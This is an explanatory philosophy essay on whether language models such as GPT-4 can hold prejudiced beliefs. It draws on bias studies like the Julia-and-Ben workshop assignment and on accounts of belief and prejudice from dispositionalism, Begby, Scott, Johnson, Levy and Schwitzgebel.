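# When is it accurate to say that a language model believes something prejudiced?

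## The question, and how a model comes to say one thing and do another

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots run on such models. Their developers train them not to voice stereotypes, which are generalisations about social groups that a person can know of without accepting. The models mostly reject stereotypes when asked about them directly, but researchers keep finding the same stereotypes in the choices the models make when they aren't asked. Whether such a model holds a prejudiced belief is an open question, partly about the models and partly about what belief is.

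Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* that GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagrees with the statement "women are bad at managing people". But the researchers also had GPT-4 write profiles of a young married couple, Julia and Ben, and asked it which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Julia the weddings workshop and Ben the management one.

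What, if anything, does GPT-4 believe about women as managers? One could take its denial as sincere and its workshop assignment as a slip, or take the assignment as showing its real belief and the denial as mere politeness. One could also hold that a program that produces likely text believes nothing in either case. The evidence is also a little weaker than it looks. Someone has to lead the management workshop, so choosing Ben once is unobjectionable, and only a tendency over many runs is informative. And because the question pairs two people with two workshops, a strong link between Julia and weddings would put Ben in management even if the model had no leaning on who manages well.

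### How developers make a chatbot

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probability of each token that could come next, based on the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", a good model assigns "be" a high probability. To write a passage, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The first stage of training is called pre-training. Developers run the model on up to trillions of words and repeatedly adjust its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe as good at continuing text but unable to reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

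A model picks up stereotypes at this stage. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2025) gives three statements about nurses that are statistically true in present-day America: they work in healthcare, they mostly wear blue at work, and they mostly wear a dress to formal events. Working in healthcare is part of what "nurse" means, while the blue clothing is a harmless accident of the times. The dress is also an accident, but most people would object to a party guest using it to guess which stranger was the nurse. Resnik argues that nothing in the objective of predicting text separates these three regularities. Learning the stereotype doesn't show that a base model accepts it, because predicting text well requires the model to continue a bigot's forum post as readily as the angry reply underneath.

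Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on sample conversations. Then, usually, people rank its answers, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Resnik stresses that the procedure also penalises the new model for straying too far from the old one. Without that penalty, it can drift into gibberish that happens to score well. Because post-training is limited by design, there is reason to expect much of the base model to survive, though it remains unclear which parts.

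Post-training teaches a model to refuse some requests, but whether it refuses can depend on the form in which a stereotype appears. The models that Bai and colleagues tested refused about 20% of the decision tasks and none of the word-association tasks, in which a model pairs words such as "wedding" or "office" with one of two names.

Answers also depend on the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's first message. *DecodingTrust* (2023), the benchmark that includes the statement about women managers, tests GPT-4 on such statements under several system prompts. GPT-4 rejects most of the statements under a neutral prompt, but agrees far more often under one that urges bias against a particular group. "GPT-4 rejects the statement" is therefore short for "GPT-4 rejects the statement under ordinary instructions."

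A model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list through dozens of layers before it produces a prediction. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with every text the model processes, while its weights stay fixed during use. If a model's weights are public, anyone with the hardware can read its activations, or overwrite them and see how the output changes. Outsiders cannot do this with GPT-4, so the only evidence in the case of Julia and Ben is the model's behaviour.

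A sceptic may be right that language models have no beliefs, but needs an account of belief to show it. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a model has no beliefs because it is a next-token predictor. That argument leaves out post-training, which optimises the model for things other than prediction. Also, the goal that shaped a system is not a full description of what the system does. One could make a similar mistake about animals by concluding from natural selection that all they ever do is reproduce.

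### Four accounts of belief

Philosophers use "believe" to mean taking something to be true, whether or not you are thinking about it at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) describes the main accounts of what this involves, three of which matter for language models. A fourth view comes from AI research.

According to dispositionalism, believing something means being disposed to act, speak and react in the ways typical of believing it. A dispositionalist would look at GPT-4's whole pattern of behavior, including both its denials and its workshop choices, and would care about its inner workings only so far as they support that pattern.

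Interpretivism, also called interpretationism, holds that a system has whatever beliefs the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. On this view, GPT-4 would believe that women are bad managers if attributing that belief and suitable goals to it accounted for its behaviour more simply and accurately than the alternatives.

Representationalism holds that believing something means having an internal state that has that content and plays the right causal role. On this account, GPT-4's outputs are only evidence of belief. To determine whether it believes that "women are bad at managing people", we would have to find out whether some state inside it has that content and influences its inferences and decisions.

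*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a language model as something like an author who can voice many characters, or personas, and says that post-training makes one of them, the Assistant, the default. On this persona view, beliefs belong primarily to the character, so we have to ask whether the same character rejected the statement and picked Ben.

The persona view is about who holds the belief, so it can be combined with any of the other three views. Smolin and Wilder (2026), whose approach in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* is close to interpretivism, also face the question of who the believer is. They found that attributing beliefs to the most capable models helps predict their behavior, but they still have to ask whether those beliefs belong to the base model, to one running conversation or to a persona.

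### Five explanations of a suppressed output

A suppressed output is something a model would have said before post-training and now refuses, denies or avoids. A persisting attitude is a belief or belief-like state that remains after training has suppressed its open expression. Anyone with the model from before and after post-training can check for suppressed outputs, but a persisting attitude is a hypothesis about what explains them.

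In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with public weights, whether they agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons and negative traits. The base model's bias score was 49.6% and the post-trained model's was 8.1%. Post-training clearly suppressed the biased answers. But a model with no leaning would also score roughly 50% by guessing, so even this result falls well short of showing that the base model believed the statements.

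At least five things could be going on when an output disappears in this way.

1. Post-training deleted the association, and nothing is left to express. Bai and colleagues suggest this for small models: two of the smallest they tested showed the least word-association bias, and they suspect that training erased there what larger models kept.
2. The association is intact and masked. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compares base and post-trained versions in three open model families, and in each the stereotyped preference still depends on largely the same places inside the model.
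3. Post-training redirected the association to other tasks. While Llama 3's agreement with the open statements collapsed, its tendency to pair "black" with the bad words in an association task rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.
4. The test measured something else. In that same association task, Llama 3 seems to have read "black" and "white" as colours. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the score fell to 38.5%, below an even split.
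5. A different persona is speaking. GPT-4 under a hostile system prompt agrees with stereotypes that it otherwise rejects, and on this explanation the prompt has called up a character other than the Assistant.

These explanations can be true together, of different models or of different tasks in one model, and the same result often fits several of them, which is why the Llama 3 figures appear in the list twice. Sun and colleagues lean towards a version of masking. They propose that the post-trained model has safeguards that switch on when it represents race, and that an ambiguous word does not trigger them. To test this, they took a smaller Llama 3 and replaced its activations for "black" and "white" with activations from a text that was plainly about race. The bias score dropped from 97.3% to 71.2%. A critic who thinks the task was about colours all along would also expect a drop, because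 on that view the model was not stereotyping people until the researchers changed what the words meant. It is harder for the critic to explain why the score stayed well above an even split. Either some racial association was coming through or the replacement only partly worked.

Resnik compares reducing bias to squeezing a balloon, which then bulges somewhere else. The comparison illustrates redirection well, but showing that bias has been redirected requires comparing results for the same groups across different tasks. Otherwise, the "bulge" may be an unrelated bias that was there from the start. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) makes this comparison, using seven types of task for the same identity groups.

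Claims of masking often rest on weaker evidence than the internal comparisons in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) argues that GPT-4's cultural biases are "hidden, not removed", mainly on the grounds that removing a bias is technically difficult. That difficulty is a reason to expect masking, but it doesn't show that masking occurred. The paper also reports that when researchers asked GPT-4 to respond as a Chinese person to the claim that it is bad to work all of the time, it gave "disagree" the highest probability, though actual Chinese annotators moderately agreed. This response could reveal a masked stereotype. It could equally be GPT-4 playing a persona, as instructed, and misjudging what that person would think.

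The best-known test of implicit bias in people, the Implicit Association Test, times how fast they sort words into paired categories. Psychologists have argued for decades over what it measures. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one increasingly popular answer, that implicit bias comes from automatically learning which concepts occur together. If that is right about people, we would expect a language model to score as biased too, because its training consists of learning what occurs with what. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) studies attitudes to a way of speaking Dutch that mixes in words from several immigrant languages. It concludes that an indirect task can reveal an association without giving evidence of an underlying implicit attitude.

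Models often profess one thing and choose another, whether or not prejudice is involved, so a mismatch doesn't prove that training has hidden something. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares the general values that models declare on a questionnaire with the values behind their choices in concrete scenarios. The average correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people. Not every model shows a mismatch, though. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tests whether models show more bias when a question only hints at someone's group than when it names the group. All eight open-weight models did when the question lacked the information to settle the answer, while three closed commercial models scored nearly the same either way. Those three may have lost the association or may mask it more thoroughly, and this test can't distinguish between the two.

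### Three questions that people run together

Someone who hears about Julia and Ben and says "so GPT-4 is sexist" has answered three questions at once.

One question is whether the output is biased, meaning that the text or decision treats social groups differently. Calling an output biased makes no claim about belief. Resnik defines harmful bias precisely by comparing the outputs a model gives with those it would give without the information it ought not to use. The measure is D(P(output | all the information used) ‖ P(output | permitted information only)), where D measures how far two probability distributions differ and is zero when they match. (Resnik's printed formula takes the inverse of D, which would make a model that ignored the forbidden information infinitely biased, so the inverse is best dropped.) If hiding the couple's sexes from GPT-4 would change how often it sends Ben to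 management, its output is biased in this sense, and one can establish that without any theory of mind.

Another question is whether the system believes something. A spreadsheet that ranks job applicants by postcode may treat ethnic groups very differently, but nobody thinks it has beliefs. Conversely, if models have persisting attitudes, a model could believe something about a group and, because of its post-training, never show it in any output that a user sees.

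If a model does hold a belief, we still have to ask whether that belief is prejudiced. A prejudice is a belief or attitude about a social group that is poorly supported by evidence, ill-willed or morally faulty, and accounts differ on which of these matters. A model that believed most American nurses are women would hold a true and well-supported belief, even if one objected to how the model used it. The question can be hard to settle even for people. *Am I a racist?*, a philosophical paper about people with implicit racial attitudes, considers three standards for calling someone racist, based on belief, behaviour and feeling. It argues that such people don't count as racists by any of these standards, but that saying flatly that they are not racists would be misleading too.

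## What makes a belief prejudiced

Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief about a social group prejudiced. With people, the disagreement often makes little practical difference, because a bigot usually both ignores the evidence and dislikes the group. But a language model, if it can have beliefs, might do one without the other.

### One sentence, held in four ways

Gabbrielle Johnson's philosophical paper *Algorithmic Bias* compares bias in people with bias in software, and one of its examples is the stereotype "elderly people are bad with computers." A person can have this stereotype in at least four ways.

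The first way to know a stereotype is to know that people hold it. A novelist needs that knowledge to write a condescending shop assistant, and a base model needs it to predict the shop assistant's next line. A model with only this knowledge could correctly report what people say about the elderly, but would have no reason to treat an elderly user differently.

A person can also accept a statistical claim, such as that people over 75 are on average less practised with computers than 30-year-olds. Surveys could confirm or refute this. It is weak evidence about an 80-year-old stranger called Jan, and almost no evidence once you learn that she spent her career writing software.

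Accepting a generic is different. Generics are generalisations without a word like "all" or "most", and they can be true despite exceptions. For example, "mosquitoes spread the West Nile virus" is true although most mosquitoes don't carry it. *On Prejudice* (Vinten, 2025) takes up the philosopher M. Giulia Napolitano's distinction between two kinds of generic. "American barns are red" is about how common red barns are, while "sea turtles are long-lived" is about something in the nature of sea turtles, and is true even though many die young. Napolitano argues that prejudiced generics are of the second kind. Someone who accepts the sentence about the elderly in this way thinks that being old makes people bad with computers, and should expect today's young programmers to be bad with them by 80, whereas someone who accepts only the statistic can expect the gap to close as those programmers age.

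Finally, a person can value elderly people less, and think it matters less whether they can use their bank's website. This attitude isn't a claim about their abilities, so no survey could refute it. Someone could hold it and still believe that elderly people are excellent with computers.

If a model agrees with the sentence on a questionnaire, it could be accepting the statistic, accepting the generic, or just repeating what people say. We would learn more by asking it about Jan the retired programmer, or about what today's thirty-year-olds will be like in fifty years.

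### Prejudice as a fault in handling evidence

On what Vinten calls the standard account, a prejudice is a belief held without proper regard to the evidence. Under a test the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954, a mistaken judgement is only a prejudgement, not a prejudice, if the person would correct it on learning more. The philosopher Miranda Fricker illustrates the difference with Solomon, a boy from an isolated farming community where everything he hears and reads suggests that women are half as good as men at abstract thinking. His belief is an honest mistake while he is at home, but he is prejudiced if he goes to university, studies alongside women who are obviously good at abstract thinking and still doesn't change his mind.

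The philosopher Endre Begby disagrees. He defines a prejudice by its content, as a negative stereotype about a group, and argues that Solomon could rationally keep his for some time. The belief is a generic, which allows exceptions, so a few brilliant women don't refute it. Solomon's neighbours may also have warned him that outsiders would deny it. McKenna explains in a review of Begby's book *Prejudice* that this warning could give Solomon a reason to discount the denials before he hears them. In Cardiff University's *Prejudiced Belief* (2021), a blog post about the book, Begby writes that what families and schools tell us is evidence, sometimes strong evidence. Some people have the bad luck to grow up where their evidence supports a prejudice.

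Napolitano replies that if Solomon's belief is about the nature of women, much more counts against it than the number of clever women he has met. At university, Solomon will learn that academic disciplines long excluded women, which explains why his local library had no such books by them. Napolitano concedes that this doesn't prove that prejudice is always irrational. Vinten further objects that Begby's definition picks out the wrong people. He borrows a case from Thomas Kelly in which three people consider the claim that men are more violent than women. The first believes it on solid evidence. The second believes it out of hostility to men and has never looked at the evidence. The third has seen the evidence but rejects the claim because he wants the sexes to be alike. Begby's definition makes the first person prejudiced and the third not, which is backwards. If Vinten is right, as he seems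 to be, a researcher who counts how many ugly sentences a model agrees with hasn't measured prejudice, because the count leaves out how the model holds the claims.

Neither version rules out a model from the start, since both require beliefs that are answerable to evidence and neither mentions feelings. A model's evidence, if it has any, is the text it learned from and whatever a user shows it. It would be hard to excuse a model the way we excuse Solomon at home, because its training text contains both the stereotype and a great deal of the published case against it. The amounts may be very unequal, though. Johnson cites an analysis of Google searches in which people were two and a half times as likely to ask whether their son was gifted as to ask the same about their daughter. Training on prediction rewards a model for matching what people write, whether or not it is true. A model that came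 to believe whatever its text repeated most often would be handling evidence badly, because it would be treating repetition as proof.

Allport's test needs some adjusting for language models. A deployed model's weights don't change, so it will repeat tomorrow an error that a user corrected today, out of a lack of memory rather than stubbornness. A fairer test would present good evidence within one conversation and check whether the model's judgements change, including its judgements about people in tasks that never mention the stereotype. Post-training mostly can't replace this test, because rewarding a model for denying a stereotype is more like fining a person for voicing it than like showing them a study. A model that denies the stereotype after such training hasn't thereby shown that it responds to evidence.

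Scott (2025), in *Putting Racism Back in the Head*, defines racist attitudes more by what they do than by where they came from. An attitude about racial groups is racist if it is at least partly cognitive, meaning that it represents the group as being some way, and if it distorts the truth when it shapes a person's other attitudes about such groups. How racist a person is depends on how many such attitudes they have and how significant these are. The attitude does not have to be irrational, so someone raised among racists and shielded from all counter-evidence can still be racist. It does not have to be a full belief either. Scott's examples include a person who is 70% confident that white people are superior, and one who doesn't think he believes that Black people are violent but finds that they "kind of seem to be".

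This is probably the easiest of the accounts for a model to satisfy, and its structure doesn't seem specific to race. Scott does not apply it to models, however. He holds that we judge people by their attitudes and algorithms by their outcomes, and that judging people by outcomes alone would come close to treating them as mere means. That is a good reason not to judge people as we judge tools, but it leaves open how to judge a tool that has attitudes. If models have attitudes, Scott's definition applies to them unchanged.

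### Ill will and disregard

Other philosophers locate prejudice in a person's feelings and desires. J. L. A. Garcia holds that racism is at its core hatred or ill will towards people because of their race, though he counts indifference to them as a less central form. Scott's main counterexample is a boxing coach who believes that Black men are disposed to violence. The coach admires violence, so he treats the Black teenagers at his gym with special warmth and respect. He bears them no ill will, yet he seems racist. If that is right, ill will isn't necessary for racism, although it may well be sufficient.

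An account that required hatred would exclude any system without feelings, and biased outputs alone give no reason to think a model has feelings. Indifference is harder to assess. A thermostat is indifferent to everyone, but people don't resent it because it doesn't take anyone's interests into account. An assistant, however, might rank requests for help mainly by how much each person needs it, yet reliably put elderly people behind younger people with the same need. This assistant does take people's interests into account, and it counts some people's interests for less. That looks like a minimal form of disregard, and it would not require feelings. It would also be a case of valuing a group less, which could occur without any false belief about elderly people.

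### Can a belief wrong someone?

Suppose a shop security guard decides, because of a customer's race, that she is probably a shoplifter, but says and does nothing about it. Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder hold that he has wronged her just by believing this, which they call doxastic wronging. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu discusses Spencer, an internet commenter and waiter who expects Black diners to tip badly and links to studies in which they did tip less on average. She grants for the sake of argument that Spencer has made no mistake with the evidence. She assumes that he still seems to wrong the diner in front of him, and argues that we need moral norms for belief to explain how.

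Many philosophers resist this. Some place the wrong "downstream" of the belief, in what Spencer does to the diner, partly because people can't choose their beliefs as they choose their actions. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* accepts that some beliefs seem to wrong people but argues that they don't. Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, describe the underlying puzzle. Moral considerations don't make a belief any more or less likely to be true, so they seem to be the wrong kind of reason for or against holding it. But if the evidence already counts against the belief, the moral objection seems to add nothing. Their own approach starts from what we expect of one another in how we think about each other.

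Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, suggest that a machine might wrong someone in this way. Their example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants in American courts will reoffend. It gave a defendant named Brisha Borden a high risk score, and they find it intuitive that this "belief" wronged her whether or not a judge acted on it. But they leave open whether the algorithm itself could have done the wronging. If the wrong consists in disappointing an expectation that we rightly have of other people, a model can commit it only if we can rightly expect the same of a model. The fact that people feel insulted by software doesn't show that this expectation is reasonable.

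Doxastic wronging also requires a victim. When GPT-4 gave Julia the weddings workshop and Ben the management one, it wronged neither of them, because they don't exist. At most it wronged women in general, but the standard examples of doxastic wronging are about individuals. So this account doesn't quite rule out models, but it is of little use for interpreting most of the tests researchers run on them.

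### Levy's three standards

A post-trained model may seem like a well-meaning person with implicit biases. The philosopher Neil Levy reports that he scores as moderately biased on the Implicit Association Test. In *Am I a racist?*, he answers the title question with a firm "no" because of his explicit attitudes and a weak "yes" because of his implicit ones.

Under the doxastic standard, a racist is someone with racist beliefs. Levy argues that implicit attitudes respond too poorly to evidence to be beliefs. In one experiment, people learned that members of one invented group mostly did good things and members of another mostly did bad things. The experimenters then said they had mixed up the groups. People's explicit opinions reversed, but their implicit attitudes didn't. Levy concludes that implicit attitudes are something between associations and beliefs, though this is disputed.

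By the behavioural standard, a racist is someone disposed to discriminate. One meta-analysis that Levy cites found a correlation of 0.148 between scores on the Implicit Association Test and discriminatory behaviour, so the scores account for about 2% of the variation in that behaviour. A rival analysis found a correlation of 0.236, which accounts for between 5% and 6% of the variation. Both found that explicit attitudes predict behaviour much better. Levy accepts that the small effects matter, because they add up to many acts of discrimination across a population of millions, but he thinks explicit attitudes are a better guide to what a person is disposed to do.

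The affective standard concerns feelings. Implicit bias seems to involve brief, faint feelings of anxiety or disgust, and Levy accepts that these are morally objectionable. But he points out that you can feel anxious around someone and still wish them well, which is much harder if you hate them.

Levy concludes that people like him are "a little bit racist". His argument transfers badly to models because his firm reasons for denying that such people are racist all come from their explicit attitudes. Levy stipulates that his egalitarian is sincere, but whether GPT-4 is sincere when it rejects "women are bad at managing people" is in dispute. His behavioural argument relies on measurements showing that what people profess predicts most of what they do, and one would have to show the same for each model. A model without feelings would feel no disgust, but it would also lack the desire for other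 people's welfare that Levy counts in the biased egalitarian's favour. Calling a model "implicitly biased" therefore implies that it is sincerely egalitarian, which nobody has shown.

### Bias without a belief

Johnson's *Algorithmic Bias* raises a more basic doubt with the example of a program that predicts whether people are good or bad with computers. Its training data gives each person's age and a label, "good" or "bad". To classify a new person, the program finds the five people in the data closest in age and assigns the majority label. If most of the older people in the data are labelled "bad", the program will also label Jan, an older person who is not in the data, "bad".

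The program contains only some labelled examples and a method of measuring distance, but it behaves as if it also contained the rule that elderly people are bad with computers. Johnson calls this kind of bias "truly implicit" and thinks that people can have it too. One of Jan's colleagues helps her join a video call because he believes that elderly people are bad with computers. Another also rushes to help, but sincerely says that elderly people are as good with computers as anyone. The second colleague may unconsciously believe the stereotype, or her mind may work somewhat like the program and compare Jan with people she has met before.

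Removing age from the data may not change how the program treats elderly people. Johnson imagines replacing age with how much a person trusts Fox News, whose viewers had a median age of 65. The program would then treat elderly people much as before without being given their ages.

In *Varieties of Bias* (2024), Johnson generalises the point. A woman called Mary applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics. The first evaluator rejects her because he believes that women are naturally worse at abstract thought, and has written books saying so. The second believes in equality, but Mary somehow seems less suitable to him. The third is an algorithm trained on the careers of past students, and most of the successful ones were men. Johnson counts all three as having the same bias, because each moves from "Mary is a woman" to "Mary is unsuitable". Only the first plainly holds the prejudiced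 belief. Any of the three processes could also have sent Ben to the management workshop, so we can't tell from that result which one GPT-4 used.

Unlike the five-neighbour program, which cannot represent the sentence "elderly people are bad with computers", a language model can explain the sentence and argue for or against it. It might therefore have the stereotype both as a claim it can discuss and as a pattern in how it processes descriptions of people. For the model to hold the prejudiced belief, the claim would have to influence its decisions about Jan. Johnson thinks that deep neural networks, which include language models, are unlikely to contain anything close to explicit stereotype rules. But she offers this as a plausible guess, and her worked example is far simpler than any chatbot.

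Even a truly implicit bias might count as prejudice on a broad enough account. Scott (2025) suggests that such biases are about race in a derivative sense, and that this is enough for prejudice. *Racist perception* (Scott 2026) treats the question as more open. The five-neighbour program would still fall outside the 2025 definition, since it has no other attitudes for its bias to distort. A language model with beliefs would have such attitudes, so a bias that isn't itself a belief could make its beliefs about individual people prejudiced.

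### Does prejudice require moral agency?

Someone might object that only a moral agent, a being that can understand right and wrong and be held responsible for its actions, can be prejudiced. On this view, a language model can be inaccurate, as a crooked ruler is, but not prejudiced.

The reply is strongest against accounts that make prejudice a moral matter. If prejudice is a vice, only something capable of vice can have it, and the same probably goes for doxastic wronging. The reply is compatible with calling laws and institutions racist. The dissertation *That's (Also) Racist!* defends that usage and holds agents accountable for intervening on racist norms and policies. But a racist policy doesn't believe anything, so the usage shows only that racism can exist without a prejudiced believer.

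As an objection to the evidence-based accounts, the reply confuses prejudice with blame. A six-year-old who believes that girls are stupid, and keeps believing it however many clever girls he meets, is prejudiced, although few people would hold him fully responsible. To be prejudiced, he must be able to take in evidence, because otherwise he couldn't handle it badly. The crooked ruler lacks that ability, so it can't be prejudiced. Whether a language model has the ability is partly an empirical question, and it doesn't depend on whether the model understands right and wrong.

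Begby also argues that people who couldn't have known better may be blameless for their prejudice and still owe something to those it harmed, such as compensation or the return of a lost opportunity. The victims shouldn't have to prove that anyone was wicked to claim it. A model can't pay compensation, so a job applicant it unfairly rejected would have to claim compensation from the company that built or used the model, and her claim wouldn't depend on whether the model believed anything about her.

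## Dispositionalism: belief as a pattern of behaviour and reaction

For a dispositionalist, whether a hiring model believes anything about the women it rejects depends on what it would say and do in many other situations. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has been developing a version of this view for about 25 years and has recently applied it to language models.

### The profile of a belief

A disposition is a tendency to do something under certain conditions. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water, even while it sits dry in a jar. One example in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who believes this has behavioural dispositions, such as tendencies to say so if asked and to go to the fridge when she wants a beer. She also has cognitive dispositions, such as a tendency to conclude that there is beer in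 the house, and phenomenal dispositions, which concern conscious experience, such as a tendency to feel surprised if the fridge turns out to be empty.

Schwitzgebel calls this cluster the belief's "dispositional stereotype". "Profile" is a clearer name here, because the term does not refer to stereotypes about social groups. On his account, to believe something is just to match its profile closely enough in the respects that matter in the context. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, not even the disposition to say yes when asked. He compares beliefs to personality traits. Being hot-tempered consists in getting angry at small provocations, cooling off slowly and so on, and nobody supposes there is a further fact about whether such a person is really hot-tempered.

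People often don't act as their beliefs would lead us to expect. Joe knows there is beer in his fridge but is stingy, so he tells a thirsty guest that there isn't any. His stinginess is an excusing condition, meaning that it explains the missing behaviour and is consistent with his having the belief. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule could identify all such conditions, but he thinks we judge them partly by how much of the person's other behaviour also deviates. Joe will get himself a beer once the guest leaves. If he had denied having beer sincerely and had understood the question, we would expect him to act in other ways like someone who thinks he has none, perhaps by going out to buy some.

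### Juliet

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) describes a white philosophy professor called Juliet. She has studied the research on race and intelligence, is convinced that the races are equally intelligent, and argues for this with complete sincerity. But on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. An insightful comment surprises her more when it comes from a black student. When she helps hire an office manager, it takes more evidence to convince her that a black applicant is intelligent. She may be aware of all this and try to correct for it.

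Philosophers disagree about what people like Juliet believe, and Schwitzgebel works out what several of them would say. Aaron Zimmerman would say that she believes the races are equal and that her reactions come from something less than belief. Tamar Gendler would agree, and would call those reactions "aliefs", meaning automatic, habitual responses that aren't sensitive to evidence. David Hunter would say that she believes the races are unequal and wishes she didn't. Brie Gertler's view suggests that she believes both that they are equal and that they are unequal, and Darrell Rowbottom's view suggests that she switches between these beliefs.

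Schwitzgebel says that Juliet is in between believing in equality and not believing in it, so neither description is quite right. She isn't unsure, because she would bet heavily on equality. He compares her to his computer, which is stable except after a print job. Calling it simply stable or simply unstable would be misleading, but he could tell his son that it's stable enough for games on a plane. Similarly, we can say that Juliet believes in equality if we want to predict what she will say in a debate, while two black students she has treated unfairly can say, equally correctly, that she doesn't.

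He argues against Rowbottom that Juliet must have some general attitude even while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. He also argues, against Gendler, that habit and reasoning are too intertwined for only one of them to count towards belief. Juliet's grading makes this plausible, because she thinks about each essay and her bias still affects the mark.

Schwitzgebel accepts that Juliet might know that the races are equally intelligent without fully believing it, but most philosophers think that knowing something requires believing it. It is unclear how much her case supports dispositionalism over its rivals. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, dispute that in-between cases like hers give the view an advantage. Schwitzgebel grants that an internal state could play only part of the role of a belief, so a representationalist can allow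 for in-between cases too.

Someone who picked managers by tossing a coin and gave random answers about equality would fall short of believing in equality without coming any closer to believing in inequality. Juliet is different because her reactions all favour the same group. A model's inconsistent answers therefore don't show that it partly believes a stereotype unless the inconsistencies favour one group.

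### Holding a model to its word

Annemarie Kalis and Harmen Ghijsen defend a version of the view that they call regulative dispositionalism. They hold that whether someone has an attitude depends partly on our norms for attributing attitudes, including how much consistency we expect from a person who professes one. They build on McGeer (2015), who argues in *Mind-making practices* that talk about beliefs helps to shape minds as well as describe them. When a manager says he believes that women lead as well as men, his colleagues may ask why he promotes only men, and he may start to watch his decisions more closely.

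This helps to explain why people who discover an implicit bias usually want to change their reactions to match what they say. Changing what they say would often be easier, but the norms also concern which attitudes are morally acceptable. A representationalist can reply that social pressure explains this preference without being part of what an attitude is.

Can a language model be held to such norms? Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that models are highly norm-sensitive, meaning that they can track and adapt to linguistic norms, but entirely lack norm-responsibility, the ability to own their commitments and be accountable for them. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, is more optimistic, arguing that an AI system can be accountable if its commitments to the relevant norms are strong enough, and that we can test for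 such commitments.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why it gave Julia the weddings workshop, and it apologises and swaps the assignments. It has corrected itself in response to a norm, much as a person might. But unless something stores the correction, the next user will get the original assignment. Developers can make a lasting correction by retraining the model, but then they are the ones answering for what it said. Leighton therefore seems right about this kind of chatbot, though the argument would be weaker for a system that remembered the complaint and acted on it for months.

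We can still judge such a model by the norms for people and say that it doesn't fully believe in equality. But there are no settled norms for how much consistency to expect from a chatbot. If regulative dispositionalism is right, what the model believes will remain partly an open question until such norms are settled.

### What the belief would look like in a model

For a model to fully match the profile of believing that women are worse managers, it would need to have dispositions like these:

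- Asked whether women are worse managers, it says yes, however the question is worded.
- A woman asks whether to accept a promotion to manager, and it is more likely to advise against it than if a man with the same record had asked.
- Given matched applications for a management job, it ranks the men higher. For jobs that don't involve managing anyone, the gap shrinks or disappears.
- Told that a department thrived under a woman, it looks for another explanation, such as a strong deputy. It needs more evidence of success before recommending her for a bigger job.
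- It uses the claim in its reasoning. If it learns only that a woman has replaced a man as head of a team, it expects the team to do worse.

The comparison with other jobs matters because a model that ranks women lower for every job shows a broader bias, which may have little to do with management. Even a gap specific to management could arise because the model picked up the claim that most managers are men, that men apply for these jobs more often, or that women do them worse. The philosophical paper *Beliefs and Biases* argues that we can't say whether a bias is stable or responds to evidence until we know its exact content. For example, a model that had learned only that most managers are men might treat an unnamed manager as a man, but would have no reason to rate a woman lower when it had her record.

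Surprise is harder to identify. If a model gives a token the probability p, researchers call −log₂ p the token's surprisal. For example, if a model gives "Ben" a probability of 1/2 and "Julia" a probability of 1/8 after "The best manager we ever had was", the surprisal of "Ben" is 1 bit and that of "Julia" is 3 bits. This shows only that the model gives one name a lower probability in that sentence, which it could have learned from how often people write such things about men. The model's responses after reading about Julia's success, including how much more evidence it takes before describing her as a good manager, would better indicate something like Juliet's surprise.

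### Belief without experience

Nothing in that list requires a model to feel anything. Dispositionalists disagree about whether this matters. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls views that leave out conscious experience "narrow" and views that include it "wide", and notes that narrow views have had influential defenders. A narrow dispositionalist can apply the list unchanged to a model.

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* (2025), Schwitzgebel argues that when we ask what our friends believe, we care about what they inwardly think and feel as well as what they do. On this view, a system with no experiences could be an in-between believer at best. But this would apply to every belief the system might have, including that Paris is the capital of France. If we called a model an in-between sexist for this reason alone, we would learn nothing about how it treats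 women.

Schwitzgebel therefore introduces "belief*", pronounced "belief" by anyone in a hurry, which leaves out experience. A language model believes* a claim if it meets five conditions well enough for the purpose at hand:

1. It consistently affirms the claim when asked directly.
2. It often affirms the claim when it is relevant to something else the model is writing.
3. It rarely denies the claim, or things that plainly follow from it, and rarely professes ignorance.
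4. It commonly draws the obvious conclusions from the claim when they matter to what it is writing.
5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless the model gets new evidence against the claim.

When asked under ordinary instructions, GPT-4 denies that women are bad at managing people, so it clearly fails the first and third conditions for believing* that they are. It doesn't fully believe* the statement, no matter how many workshops it assigns to Ben. It might come much closer to believing* that women manage as well as men, and fall short only in some of its inferences and choices, which would put it in roughly Juliet's position.

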